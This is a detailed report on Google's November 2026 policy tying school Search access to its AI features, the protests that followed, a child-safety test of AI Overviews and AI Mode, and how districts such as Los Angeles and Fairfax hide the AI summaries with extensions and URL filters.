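# Google's response to the November 2026 protests over AI in schools, and what followed

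## What Google announced and what the protesters wanted

On 3 November 2026 Google told US schools that their students could use its web search engine with artificial intelligence (AI) features or not use it at all. Eight days later parents, students and teachers protested outside Google offices in Chicago, New York, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and other cities. By early December Google had said its approach was not final, but it had not offered schools a version of the search engine without AI. *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) still described the choice in the same terms on 1 December, when the change had not yet taken effect.

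### The products, and how far schools depend on them

The dispute concerns school accounts, which are Google accounts that a district issues to students in kindergarten to grade 12 (K-12). The district controls these accounts, rather than the student's family. A district employee called the administrator turns Google services on or off for them on a settings page called the Admin console.

Gemini is the name of Google's AI chatbot and the family of models behind it. For schools, it is a separate product from Search, Google's web search engine, and has its own on/off switch. Search has two AI features. AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. AI Mode lets users converse with an AI and get written answers instead of a list of links.

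Suppose a seventh grader types "why did the Roman Republic fall" into Search on a school laptop. The top of the page will usually show an AI Overview, which answers the question in a few paragraphs and links to some of its sources. Below it is a box labelled "Ask anything", added in May 2026, which takes the student into AI Mode for follow-up questions. The ordinary links are further down. If the student attaches a photograph of the worksheet, Search goes to AI Mode automatically. These details come from *Google Search* (2026), a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. The assessment found no setting that lets a child or teenager use Search without the two AI features. In a survey Common Sense Media (2026) ran earlier in the year, 75% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used AI summaries in search results, more than had used any other form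 of AI.

Google is by far the dominant provider of education technology for US schools, according to the Associated Press report *Google will cut off search access for students* (Ortutay, 2026). Many students work on Chromebooks, laptops that run Google's software, provided by their schools. Google says 150 million students and teachers worldwide use Google Classroom, its platform for setting and collecting assignments. That figure indicates how much schoolwork already goes through one company, but it doesn't show how many American students the new policy would affect, because it counts Classroom users worldwide rather than Search users in the United States.

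### The August rollout of Gemini

The November announcement partly reversed a decision Google had made that summer. In June 2026, Google announced in a blog post that it would make Gemini available to all students (Education Week, 2026). In August it switched the chatbot on for many K-12 students who use Google Classroom. A new Gemini tab let them get help with schoolwork and generate quizzes, study guides, flashcards and images. Google argued that the tab kept students' work with Gemini grounded in their own course materials.

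Accounts differ on how far the rollout reached. Ortutay wrote that until August Google had allowed schools to turn Gemini on only for students aged 18 or older. Torney, who heads AI assessments at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, described a narrower change in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*. Torney wrote that Gemini in Classroom had previously been on *by default* only for students aged 18 or older, and that the new default applied only to schools that had already given students the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook, a study tool that works from documents the user supplies. Torney's account is more likely to be right, because the institute had tested a K-12 version of the Gemini app, which it rated "High Risk", in January 2026, seven months before the rollout. Google's help page for administrators, *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom*, lists the feature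 as on by default for users of all ages, but adds that it stays off wherever a school had earlier turned it off for students under 18.

The complaint was that administrators had to notice the change and undo it, not that Google had forced Gemini on schools that had refused it. Torney noted that several administrators told *The New York Times* they learned of the change only after it had happened. Google answered that the June post had given schools time to prepare and that districts could turn Gemini off whenever they liked. Torney saw the change as part of a pattern. Google had announced the same default for the start of the 2025 school year without following through, and in August 2026 it was also introducing a setting that uses students' saved activity and location data unless someone opts out.

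Families and educators objected loudly enough that some districts acted. Chicago's school district dropped a planned Gemini rollout for high school students in August, according to Action Network's *No to Big Tech Bullies in Our Schools*, the page organisers later used to advertise the Chicago protest. By November, the country's two largest districts, New York City and Los Angeles, each had a moratorium that temporarily banned student use of generative AI while the district wrote a policy.

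### The 3 November plan

Google published its new policy in *Designing responsible AI for learning*, a blog post by Chris Phillips (2026), the company's vice president and general manager for education. Phillips announced new controls for schools and a teaching feature called Guided Learning.

The controls cover four products: Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Search. *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's post as saying that all of them will be "entirely off" for K-12 student accounts until administrators "explicitly turn them on". Google presented this as a response to schools, teachers, researchers and policymakers who wanted more control. For the three Gemini products, it is a plain retreat from August, since a district that does nothing will now have no Gemini. Students could already open Search in a browser, by contrast, without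 any decision by the district, and under the plan they will have to wait for an administrator to turn it on.

Google says schools that block its AI features will also lose Search, because AI is now part of the search technology. Rubin reported this on 19 November in *Google Says Schools Can't Have Search Without AI*, for the education news site EdSurge. This link between Search and AI is not in the sentence about the four products.

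Ross (2026) wrote in *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?*, a guide for educators, that districts can control Search and the Gemini chatbot individually, but may not be able to keep Search without the generative AI inside it. Some of the early coverage was less careful and could leave the impression that a district must accept the chatbot to keep Search. Ortutay, for instance, wrote that students would have no access to the search engine unless their school system also opted in to AI tools. On Ross's reading, districts have the following choices.

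| Product | Own switch for administrators? | What comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Yes | The chatbot |
| Gemini Notebook | Yes | The study tool |
| Gemini in Classroom | Yes | Also requires Gemini or Gemini Notebook, under Google's current rules |
| Search | Yes | AI Overviews and AI Mode |
| AI Overviews and AI Mode | No | Students get both whenever Search is on |

An administrator could therefore leave all three Gemini products off and turn on Search alone. A district that does not mind AI summaries would only need to change the setting in the Admin console. A district with a moratorium has a harder choice, because turning on Search would give students the kind of tool the moratorium forbids. *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* (Jiang, 2026) described the plan as an "on/off" switch for AI. That is accurate for Gemini, but the Search switch also controls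 the ordinary links.

Schools could already keep students off Search altogether by blocking google.com, as Common Sense Media's researchers pointed out in July. Google gave them no setting to keep the links and remove the AI, and the plan does not add one. Districts that want links without AI have had to rely on third-party blockers, such as browser extensions or web filters, that hide or block the AI features.

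Google is offering Guided Learning to schools that leave Search on. When Google's systems detect certain kinds of homework question, Search will take the student through the problem step by step. In the post's examples, a student who pastes in a complex physics problem or asks for help writing a book report would see prompts to think the work through before any answer. Google planned to start a pilot in selected US schools later in November and extend it to other districts in the following months. The feature changes how the AI responds but doesn't remove it, so it doesn't help districts that want no AI. It is also unclear how well it will stop students in a hurry from getting answers without doing the work. When Torney's institute tested the K-12 Gemini app in January, it found that the app's Guided Learning mode was easy to switch out of and that the app wrote full essays on request.

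Published accounts differ on the start date. Phillips wrote that schools would get more specifics in the "coming months", before the rollout, but named no day. On 6 November EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Put Search and Gemini Behind School Admin Controls* (2026) reported that Google had not set an effective date. By 19 November Rubin had given the start as early 2027, and other accounts mention January. These dates are compatible, since January 2027 is early in the year and about two months after the announcement. The safest description is early 2027, possibly January.

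### The protests of 11 November

Criticism began on the day of the announcement. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce US competition law, accused Google of using its search monopoly "to coerce schools into adopting AI", Ortutay reported. Josh Golin, who directs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told schools to turn off Google's AI tools as soon as they could. He also thought they should not worry about losing Search and should take the chance to find alternatives that better protect students' privacy.

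Within a week, parent groups had organised rallies. Four Norms' *No Big Tech Bullies in Our Schools Protest, November 11*, a campaign page dated 9 November, listed times and addresses for six, all at Google offices in Cambridge, New York, Chicago, Boulder (Colorado), Portland (Oregon) and the Venice district of Los Angeles. The rallies were scheduled for Veterans Day, when many students had no school, and Four Norms urged parents to bring their children. The page lists eight groups as organisers, including local ones such as Illinois Families for Public Schools, the Massachusetts AI Action Network and OR Unplugged, and others that campaign against classroom screens generally, such as Schools Beyond Screens and the Distraction Free Schools Policy Project.

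Carrillo and Schmitz (2026), in *Google employees protest AI in schools policy*, a report for the public broadcaster NPR, also counted six cities. First-hand or local news reports confirm three of them:

- **Chicago.** Seminera (2026), in *Google warned school districts about disabling AI mode for its search engine*, covered the protest for the education news site Chalkbeat.
- **Cambridge.** Seminera reported a protest there on the same day.
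- **New York.** Pak (2026), in *New Yorkers protest Google's "A.i." policies for schools*, photographed the rally.

The evidence for the Boulder, Portland and Los Angeles rallies is thinner, consisting of the organisers' schedule and a list of same-day rallies in Pak's post. Pak also lists Durham, which would bring the total to seven. Durham is not on the Four Norms page, but a late addition is plausible because the organisers had invited parents elsewhere to set up their own rallies.

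The only head count is Pak's estimate of about 50 people in New York. Pak supported the protest and urged readers to press the mayor to cancel AI pilots in high schools, so had no obvious reason to underestimate the crowd. If New York was typical, the protests were small. The organisers had not been counting on large crowds, and told parents on their page that ten people with signs made a story and fifty made a movement.

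In Chicago, organizers planned to meet in a park at three o'clock and hold a press conference outside Google's office an hour later. CBS News' *Protest against AI in schools, search block planned outside Google's Chicago office* described the organizers as parents, students and teachers. Seminera found Illinois Families for Public Schools there in the rain, along with public school students, parents and school board members. Protesters told Google "we don't want your Gemini". In New York, a coalition called A.I. Moratorium for NYC Schools held the rally. Speakers included State Senator Andrew Gounardes, newly elected state assembly member David Siffert and a four-year-old who did not want AI to replace her school. One child's sign read "Google makes you stoopid". Four Norms had suggested the slogans "Our Kids Are Not Your Beta Testers" and "Teachers, Not Tech Giants".

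The protesters' demands differed. Carrillo and Schmitz summed up theirs as access to Search without AI, which Google could grant by changing its product. The Four Norms page called on school boards and elected officials to stop giving technology companies more say over public schools than families and educators have. The Chicago organisers went further, objecting to the sharing of student data with AI companies, the environmental cost of data centres, and Chromebooks and Classroom themselves, which they said had brought no proven academic benefit. Siffert told the New York crowd that losing Search would be fine, because schools could get rid of Google entirely and search some other way. An AI-free Search would meet the demand that NPR reported, but it would not address most of the Chicago organisers' objections, and people who shared Siffert's view did not need it.

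### The test that the organisers cited

The organisers based their case that AI in Search harms children on a lawsuit that a family filed against Google that week and on the Common Sense Media test. According to a news summary quoted on the Chicago page, the tool completed children's homework every time in the test and missed signs of suicidal thinking.

The Youth AI Safety Institute ran the test between 19 May and 1 July 2026 and released the results on 15 July. Its researchers set up accounts for an 11-year-old with parental supervision and a 15-year-old without it, all with SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit content, switched on. They ran more than 2,600 prompts through AI Overviews and AI Mode. The largest groups of prompts dealt with mental health (652), bias (600) and whether answers suited a child's stage of development (502). Smaller groups covered recent events, history, homework,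 and deepfakes and other synthetic media. These totals combine both features and all accounts, so the number of distinct questions may be much lower.

On homework the result was uniform. AI Mode produced full answers to all 180 assignments, which were mathematics problem sets and humanities essays.

The overall rating was "Unacceptable Risk", the worst of the institute's five levels, but the mental health results were more mixed. For each feature, the researchers identified 214 prompts in which a child disclosed explicit symptoms, dangerous behaviour or an acute crisis, and which they judged to need a hotline or a medical referral. AI Overviews supplied one in 58% of these cases and AI Mode in 77%, against a pass mark of 95%. AI Mode passed on suicidal thinking, giving a referral 96% of the time, while AI Overviews responded properly to 71% of explicit statements and about half of indirect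 ones. The researchers took this gap as a sign that Google already had safer technology it could use. Accuracy was also a problem, with more than four in ten history questions drawing substantially different answers from one search to the next.

Google rejected the findings. *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe* (McNeal, 2026) reported that a Google spokesperson said the researchers had used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" unlike real searches. Google also said that it could not reproduce many of the results, according to eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* (2026). The first objection is partly fair for the crisis prompts, because the researchers chose them and did not measure how often children meet a harmful answer in ordinary use, a limit that eWeek also pointed out. The objection is much weaker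 for homework. Pasting an assignment into a search box is a realistic thing for a student to do, and Google's own November post used a pasted physics problem to explain why Guided Learning was needed.

Other limits matter more for schools. The test used family accounts managed through Family Link, Google's parental control service, rather than school accounts, so it did not show what a student sees behind a district's own filters and settings. All the accounts were located in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Search tailors its answers to location. Google saw a draft before publication and said it had since fixed some of the prompts, but the institute did not check this claim. The institute takes money from industry, including from makers of some of the products it evaluates, though it says it alone controls its findings.

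In July the institute recommended that Google turn off the AI features in Search by default for minors' accounts and give schools and families controls over those features. The 3 November plan turns off all of Search by default for school accounts, not just the AI features, and does not let administrators control those features separately.

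## What Google said, and whether its position changed

Google made its main concession to schools on 3 November, eight days before the protests, when it announced that its AI products would stay off for students until an administrator turned them on. Later that day it said that schools could use Search without the Gemini chatbot. It did not offer Search without AI, and in late November it was still defending that decision. None of the statements that NPR, EdSurge and the Associated Press quoted from Google in the two weeks after 11 November mentions the protests, though the protests may still have had an effect inside the company.

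### Statements before the protests

At a virtual briefing on Monday 2 November, the day before Google published the plan, Google's education head, Chris Phillips, said that a school that "simply wants AI off" has "the choice to not have Search on at all". *New AI 'Ultimatum' Sparks Concern Over Google's Power in California Schools* (LA School Report, 2026), reprinted from the California news site EdSource, reports the remark. *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026) quotes the reason Phillips gave *The New York Times*: "Search and AI are deeply integrated." Phillips told the newspaper that students whose schools ban AI would lose Search and see a message from their school saying Search was not available.

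Google's blog post of 3 November did not state this condition explicitly, as Ortutay and colleagues point out. The public learned of this part of the plan, the most disputed, from what Phillips told reporters. Someone who read only the post could take it as good news. Jodi Carreon, a Southern California mother who runs the campaign group Schools Beyond Screens, was excited when she first read that schools could turn AI off, according to NPR's *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026).

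Google tried to clear up the confusion later on 3 November with a post on X. It wrote that administrators could turn on Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Search independently, so a school could refuse the chatbot and keep the search engine. AI Overviews and AI Mode would remain part of Search. In a *Fortune* report, *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access*, Rogelberg (2026) quotes Google describing the new controls as "more choice, not less". Google also wrote that schools had told it they wanted control, and promised to "continue to engage deeply with educators".

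The post led to conflicting headlines, and some coverage treated it as a retreat. Google told the technology site Ars Technica that the clarification did not change its policy, according to *Google clarifies school AI policy, but dispute over student searches remains* (2026), a staff report on the New York local news site FingerLakes1.com. Google's account is more accurate, because the clarification corrected a misunderstanding about the chatbot and changed nothing for districts that wanted no AI in Search.

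A longer-lasting misunderstanding concerns which features the plan covers. It covers all the AI features in Search, including the AI Overviews that appear without the student asking for them. Some coverage describes it as a penalty for districts that disable AI Mode, and the headline of Chalkbeat's report on the Chicago protest mentioned only that feature. A district could object to one feature and accept the other. Los Angeles, for instance, disabled AI Mode on student devices at the start of the school year but did not remove AI Overviews until mid-November. Google's planned controls would not let districts make that choice.

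"Penalty" is also a poor description, because Search will be off by default for every school account, whatever the district thinks of AI. Google has not said in its published statements what happens if a district turns Search on and then hides the AI with a third-party blocker.

### Statements after the protests

NPR published its article on 13 November, two days after the protests. When its reporter asked for comment, Google pointed to the original announcement, in which it had said it wanted to give school leaders "control and confidence to use AI products in classrooms as they see fit". Google did not respond to further questions about whether the plan was connected to recent antitrust cases. NPR discloses that Google is one of its financial supporters.

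On 19 November Rubin quoted a Google spokesperson as saying that the company heard "parents and teachers' concerns about students using AI to shortcut learning" and shared the goal of helping students learn. This is close to the X post of 3 November, which acknowledged concern about students using AI "to shortcut schoolwork". The earlier post referred to schools and educators, while the later statement also mentions parents, who had organised most of the rallies. This difference is weak evidence that Google's position had changed, because parents had been complaining about its AI since August and the new wording came with no new offer.

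The report by Ortutay and colleagues, first published on 25 November, is the clearest evidence of Google's position after the protests. Google insisted that AI Overviews were integral to Search and could not be separated from it. It had told the Associated Press much the same at the beginning of the month, saying it was not possible to take AI out of its search products. Google also said it was building its new learning features "in partnership with educators" and was "listening closely".

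A Google spokesperson also reportedly told EdSurge that the company's approach isn't final, which could suggest some flexibility, but the date of the remark is unconfirmed. If the spokesperson made it for EdSurge's article of 19 November, it probably came after the protests, although reporters often gather comments over several days. Even then, the spokesperson may not have been responding to the protesters, because Google was also under pressure from a US senator, the mayor of New York, several large districts and hundreds of its own employees. The remark committed Google to very little, since the company had already promised on 3 November to give schools more details before the rollout and to keep talking to educators.

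Reports from December describe the same choice for schools. A week after Merod's article of 1 December, Altavena (2026) still referred to Google's "ultimatum" in a Chalkbeat article, *A big fight over a little box of text*.

### Which parts of the plan changed

Whether Google changed its position depends on the part of the plan. The table separates four parts that news reports often treated as one.

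| Part of the plan | Up to 10 November | From 11 November to early December |
|---|---|---|
| Default setting | Changed on 3 November: Gemini products and Search will be off until an administrator turns them on | Same |
| Separate switch for Gemini | Clarified on 3 November: Search can be on while Gemini is off | Same |
| Tie between Search and its AI features | Stated by Phillips on 2 and 3 November | Repeated by 25 November; one remark of uncertain date that the approach isn't final |
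| Timetable | "Coming months" on 3 November; early next year or January in reports of 6 to 10 November | Early 2027 in a report of 19 November |

The default setting is the only one of the four that Google clearly reversed. In August it had turned Gemini in Classroom on for many students unless their schools objected. Google changed the default in response to the complaints that followed, and announced the change before anyone had planned the November rallies, so the rallies didn't cause it. However, some of the groups behind the rallies had also campaigned against the August rollout and may have contributed to the reversal.

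The timetable became clearer but did not change. Before the protests, Rogelberg and LA School Report had reported a start early the following year or in January, and later reports gave the same timing. A postponement would have been a fairly easy concession because the new controls had not yet taken effect, but Google did not offer one in its statements to NPR, EdSurge and the Associated Press.

The tie between Search and Gemini is the part of the plan that matters most to districts with a moratorium. Before the plan, a district could restrict AI chatbots and still let students use Search for research, as New York City and Los Angeles did. The plan ends that combination for school accounts, according to a news report by Al Landes excerpted by the software developer Tsai (2026) in *Google Ties Search in Schools to Gemini*. Ortutay and colleagues write that schools have no choice to turn off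 AI altogether. That is too broad, because schools can turn off all of Google's AI, but only if they give up Search too.

### Google's case, and Guided Learning

The best argument for the plan is that students will not get a chatbot if their district's administrator misses Google's announcement. In August, an administrator who missed the company's announcement could discover that students had one. The change is an improvement for families worried about AI, because parents do not control school accounts and have to rely on someone at the district paying attention.

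The same argument gives Google a reason to include Search in the new default. Common Sense Media's tests showed that Search now writes answers to homework questions. If Google had turned off Gemini but left Search on, it could have claimed to have turned off AI while students still had a tool that would write their essays. Turning off both is more consistent. It also requires districts to decide on AI in Search, which many may never have done.

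Some people outside Google accept much of this case. Rubin reported that some education nonprofits that advocate for responsible technology use thought Google had finally given districts the off switch they had asked for, but had explained it badly. Tammy Wincup, the chief executive of the web-filtering company Securly, also thought Google was responding to districts that wanted to be able to turn AI on or off. She was surprised by the strength of the reaction, and said that people in the industry had been "having to hack all of these pieces" for decades to make them suitable for schools. Securly has a commercial interest, though. On 4 November, the day after Google's announcement, it advertised a filter that blocks both AI features in Search.

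A district can choose Gemini or refuse it, but it has less say over what students do with the chatbot afterwards. Torney noted that once Gemini is on, administrators can't stop students from using it to talk about personal, emotional or mental health topics. The institute's testers also found that the K-12 version treated a sixth grader and a high school senior the same way. Patricia Burch, a professor of education at the University of Southern California, had a broader objection. She told Rubin in an interview that Google's concessions were "very late in the game", because companies and districts settle the important questions, including safety features and data ownership, earlier, when they design products and negotiate contracts.

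Google's answer to the worry about homework is Guided Learning, a feature that is supposed to coach students through a problem. *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google was launching the tool worldwide in Google Classroom, while Search would get only the pilot in selected US schools.

Accounts of how this will work in Search differ a little. LA School Report wrote that Google would make Guided Learning the default in its search function for schools. Landes, in the passage Tsai excerpted, described two options for schools that turn Search on. One is much like the consumer version, with AI Overviews and AI chat, and the other is a Guided Learning mode powered by Gemini. Both accounts can be right if schools get the guided version unless they choose the ordinary one. Both options include AI. Gemini is the name of both the chatbot and the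 models behind it, so a district could switch off the chatbot and still have a Gemini model answering students' questions in Search.

Guided Learning would be a good answer to a parent who mainly worries that AI does the homework, if it works and students can't easily avoid it. They may well avoid it if the Search version is as easy to leave as the one in the Gemini app. Schools had little chance to find out in November. Google had planned to begin the Search pilot that month, but on the 25th Ortutay and colleagues described the feature as not yet available. Districts may therefore have to decide about Search in early 2027 with only a few weeks of evidence from other schools.

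### Why Google keeps Search and AI together

Google's stated reason is that AI is part of how Search now works. This could mean that Google uses AI throughout the system that interprets queries and ranks links, so removing all of it would require rebuilding the search engine. It could also mean that Google can't show the links without an AI-written summary above them. The first claim is plausible, but schools are asking about the second, which is hard to accept because Google ran Search without these summaries for most of its history, and several districts and filtering companies already hide them. Hiding summaries on students' screens is not the same as building a separate product, but it would give many of these districts most of what they want. Rubin suggested that the question for districts may be who should have to separate Search from AI, rather than whether anyone can.

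Cost could explain why Google does not want to do the work. José Antonio Bowen, a consultant on classroom technology and former president of Goucher College, told Rogelberg that Google and other companies seemed to be streamlining their products and integrating AI into them, "surely reducing internal costs". One version of Search for everybody is simpler to maintain than a special one for schools. Bowen offered no figures, and Google has not given cost as a reason in its public statements about the plan. In a Hacker News comment that Tsai reproduced, an anonymous user complained that Gmail users can't turn off its generative AI without also losing older automatic features, such as inbox sorting. If this one account is right, Google's practice may extend beyond schools.

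Tracy Pizzo, who worked at Google for more than a decade and left in 2022, suggested to NPR that the company had a legal motive. Online publishers had brought two antitrust cases against Google in Washington, complaining that AI Overviews harmed their businesses. Their argument depended on showing that AI Overviews and Search were separate products. The judge dismissed the cases around the beginning of October after deciding, according to Pizzo, that they were one integrated product. Pizzo argued that an off switch for schools would be evidence that the two can be separated, and would undermine Google's victory.

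The theory fits the timing, and it would explain why Google has been so firm about what looks like a modest request and why Phillips and other representatives keep using the word "integrated" or something close to it. But Pizzo had been gone from Google for four years and was interpreting the decision, not describing how the company made it. The antitrust experts NPR consulted were not fully convinced by the theory but did not rule it out. The ruling also can't explain why the off switch was missing, since Common Sense Media's researchers had already looked for one without success by July. At most, the ruling (or the wish to win the cases while they were pending) could have given Google a reason not to add one.

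Many critics attribute the policy to Google's commercial interests. Jared Cooney Horvath, a neuroscientist and former teacher, told Rogelberg that Google was probably "doubling down" to make people use AI, and that he saw no reason for the policy in terms of learning. Lila Byock, the founder of Schools Beyond Screens, called the plan a "desperate attempt to maintain its stranglehold on public education" in a statement quoted by LA School Report. Google does have a lot of business in schools to protect. By 2017, Chromebooks already made up more than half of the devices sent to US classrooms.

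Internal Google documents give this explanation some support. NBC News reported in January 2026 that they described schools as a source of future users. In one November 2020 presentation, Google employees argued that getting students used to the company's products could win their loyalty early and "potentially for life". According to Rogelberg, Google replied to the NBC report that the documents "mischaracterized our work".

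The presentation is good evidence that at least some people at Google saw schoolchildren as future customers. It is much weaker evidence about the 3 November plan, because it was six years old by then and predates the AI features in Search, so it can't show why Google tied the two together. A company that wanted lifelong loyalty might also be expected to avoid a policy that has large districts looking at other search engines. If Google simply wanted as many students as possible to use AI, it would have done better to keep its August default, because some districts will never get round to turning Gemini on. The commercial explanation is more convincing for the tie than for the plan as a whole. Google may have judged that most districts would accept AI in Search rather than lose Search, and that giving up the default would do it little harm.

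Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, saw the plan as a response to the moratoriums. "The timing is not coincidental," Gonez said at a committee meeting on 13 November, according to Merod. Gonez argued that the country's two largest districts had taken a strong stand on AI, and then one of the largest technology companies had told them they had to accept it. New York City and Los Angeles had announced their moratoriums in September, about two months before the plan. That timing is equally consistent with pressure on those districts and with Google's own account, that it spent the autumn listening to complaints about the August rollout and then changed the default.

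Hank Thiele, an Illinois superintendent who has worked with Google's education products for nearly two decades, was more inclined to blame poor communication. Thiele told NPR that the company had bungled the message, may have badly damaged schools' trust, and should have "just plainly said, 'Our bad'". Thiele also expected Google to listen to feedback. Poor communication explains the first day well, when a blog post about giving schools more control left out the condition that would anger them most. It does not explain the weeks that followed, because by the evening of 3 November Google had clarified what it meant and confirmed that schools could not have Search without AI.

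## Los Angeles and Fairfax County: blocking the AI summaries themselves

Some districts removed the AI summaries from students' screens without Google's help and kept the ordinary links. Fairfax County, Virginia, built a tool to hide the summaries months before the 3 November plan, and Los Angeles took AI Overviews off student devices within two weeks of it. Both changes are close to what NPR's reporters understood the protesters to want, so they are a practical test of Google's claim that AI cannot be taken out of Search.

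### Los Angeles, September to November 2026

The Los Angeles Unified School District has about half a million students. In September 2026 it announced a one-year moratorium. According to Ortutay and colleagues, it bans all students from kindergarten to grade 12 from using AI on school devices. The moratorium covers more grades than New York City's, which applies only to elementary and middle schools, but it does not apply to students' own phones or family computers.

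AI Mode was already off for students by then, though teachers and other staff kept it, according to Jack Kelanic, the district's chief information officer. AI Overviews stayed on, so for about two months students who searched on a school laptop could still get an AI-written answer without asking for one, even though the district had forbidden them to use AI. Merod writes that Los Angeles has reportedly used a third-party app to block the summaries since its restrictions began in September. That could mean the blocking started earlier, but Ortutay and colleagues, whose account is more detailed, put the change in mid-November.

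The Los Angeles school board's AI committee met on Friday 13 November, ten days after Google announced its plan and two days after the protests. Members of Schools Beyond Screens LA spoke at the meeting. Board member Kelly Gonez questioned the timing of Google's plan and called the plan a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage".

Kelanic sounded less trapped, telling a meeting of the committee, to applause, that the district did not have to keep Google's products if the changes conflicted with its priorities. "We can change the default search engine literally overnight," he said. That is probably true, but a new default would only change where Chrome sends a search that a student types into the address bar. Students could still open Google's own page unless the district also blocked it, and the district would still depend on any other Google products it used. It is unclear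 whether Kelanic spoke on 13 November, because Ortutay and colleagues, whose report first appeared on 25 November, place his remarks at a committee meeting "last week". Either the committee met again or the report is slightly off.

By Monday 16 November, AI Overviews had disappeared from Google searches on district devices, though the district had made no announcement. "It was the talk of the playground," said Bridie Lee, a leader of Schools Beyond Screens LA. The group asked parents for videos of their children's laptop screens, which showed search results with no summary. Activists then contacted the district, which confirmed that it had disabled the feature.

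The exact date therefore depends on the campaigners' account, but the district also confirmed the change itself to Rubin. The timing suggests that the meeting caused the change, or at least sped it up, though a district with half a million students may well have been preparing it before the parents spoke.

The district told the Associated Press that it had temporarily suspended AI Overviews to keep students' experiences "age-appropriate and safe". It did not say when the suspension would end. It might last until the moratorium expires, the district finishes its policy or Google offers something better. The district told Rubin that it would keep evaluating whether "these and any digital tools support student learning", which does not rule out any of these possibilities.

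The district has not publicly named the tool it used either. Ortutay and colleagues thought it was probably third-party software, because the district mentioned such tools in its statement. TechSpot's *Google says AI can't be separated from Search* (2026) reached the same conclusion on the grounds that Google offers no setting to remove the summaries. This is very likely right, but it is an inference. It is also unclear whether the block works when a student signs in to a school account on a home computer.

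On 18 November, two days after the block removed the summaries, *The New York Times* reported that Los Angeles was one of several large districts considering search engines other than Google, as Rubin noted.

### Fairfax County's plug-in, and one from Michigan

Fairfax County Public Schools, the country's ninth-largest district, acted earlier. Its staff developed a browser plug-in that hides AI-generated answers in students' search results. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on the plug-in in September 2026, before Google's announcement, so the district was reacting to the AI summaries themselves.

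Districts had few other options. In *Feature Request*, a post on a Google discussion forum, a school administrator wrote that Google's support staff had confirmed the Admin console had no control for restricting AI Mode. The administrator had already restricted the Gemini app, but students could reach a similar chatbot through a button on every search page. A district could block Google's search page altogether, but many would find that hard to justify. In The Next Web's *Common Sense Media says Google's AI Search poses an "unacceptable risk"*, Amanda Bickerstaff of AI for Education asked, "What are you going to say? That kids can't search the web?"

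It is not publicly known how well the Fairfax plug-in works. News reports describe what it hides, but not how often a summary gets through or how much work the district does to maintain it. They are also unclear about whether it blocks AI Mode as well as the summaries. After Google's announcement, the district told EdSurge that it was "reviewing" the changes and their possible effect on its technology policy, but did not commit to keeping the plug-in.

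Niles Community Schools in Michigan made a similar tool public, which gives a better idea of the work involved in blocking the summaries. Jim Tyler, the district's director of technology, wrote a free extension for Google's Chrome browser that removes AI Overviews and AI Mode and leaves the ordinary results. On the store page for *Hide AI Overview* (Tyler, 2026), he writes that it is meant to get students to engage with primary sources. The version there dates from January 2026 and is about 16 kilobytes, smaller than a typical photograph.

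A single district can evidently build such a tool, but keeping it working is harder. According to Rubin, Tyler's instructions cover how to install the extension across a district, how to stop students from turning it off, and what to do when Google changes its search page, which it does often. It is unknown whether any schools use the extension. Fairfax's plug-in presumably needs the same upkeep, since it also hides part of a page that Google can change at any time.

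### How a blocker works on a school Chromebook

Districts use Google's Admin console to install extensions that hide Google's AI. An extension is a small program that runs inside the browser. The administrator selects one in the console, and Chrome installs it for the chosen group of students. According to xFanatical, a company that sells an extension called Safe Doc, the administrator opens the console's page for apps and extensions, chooses the users, pastes in a short setting and saves.

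When a seventh grader searches for why the Roman Republic fell, Chrome sends Google a web address containing the question. Google's servers find the links and, if Google's systems predict that it would help, write a summary. Chrome then displays the page that comes back. A blocker can change or refuse the address before the request reaches Google, or alter the page after it arrives.

The simplest method to understand is hiding the summary in the page. Styling rules, written in a language called CSS, tell the browser how to display each part of a web page. An extension can add a rule that makes the summary's box invisible. Grivi's *DeSlop*, a free extension with only a handful of users but an unusually clear description, does this and also watches the page for changes, because the summary can appear a moment after the links. If the styling rule fails, *DeSlop* looks for the heading "AI Overview"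 in nine languages and removes the box beneath it. It is designed to leave the ordinary results nearby in place.

This method leaves the rest of the results page alone, but Google still receives the question and writes an answer that the student doesn't see. Tom's Guide's *Tired of Google's AI Overviews?* makes the same point about another extension, Bye Bye, Google, which hides the AI elements without modifying the back end of Search. The method also breaks easily. If Google renames the box, the styling rule no longer matches anything, and if it changes the heading too, the fallback fails as well. The maker of *Hide Google AI Overviews and Mode*, an extension with 100,000 users, warns that it needs an update whenever Google changes its CSS. Until the update arrives, students may see the summaries again.

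A blocker can instead send every search to Google's Web filter, a view that contains only links. It does this by adding a short code, "udm=14", to the search address before Google receives the search. Google then returns a page without a summary, so the blocker does not have to hide one. This method is less sensitive to changes in the design of the results page, but it stops working if Google changes the code or withdraws the view.

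The links-only view also removes things a school may want to keep. Grivi says it drops knowledge panels, the boxes of basic facts about a person or place, along with advertisements and shopping results. A broad rule can do more damage. One in Broadcom's *Edge SWG policy to block AI Mode search*, instructions for a web filter that organisations run on their networks, replaces any number after "udm=" with 14. Google also uses "udm=" numbers for other kinds of results, so the rule could turn a student's image search into a list of text links.

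The third method targets AI Mode, whose requests contain the code "udm=50". A filter can refuse any request that contains this code, and Broadcom's simplest version of the rule is one line long. Grivi's extension deletes the code instead, so the student lands on the ordinary results page. Cisco, which makes network equipment, publishes its own instructions for blocking requests to AI Mode. Connections to Google are encrypted, so a network filter has to decrypt them to read the code, while a browser extension can read it without that step.

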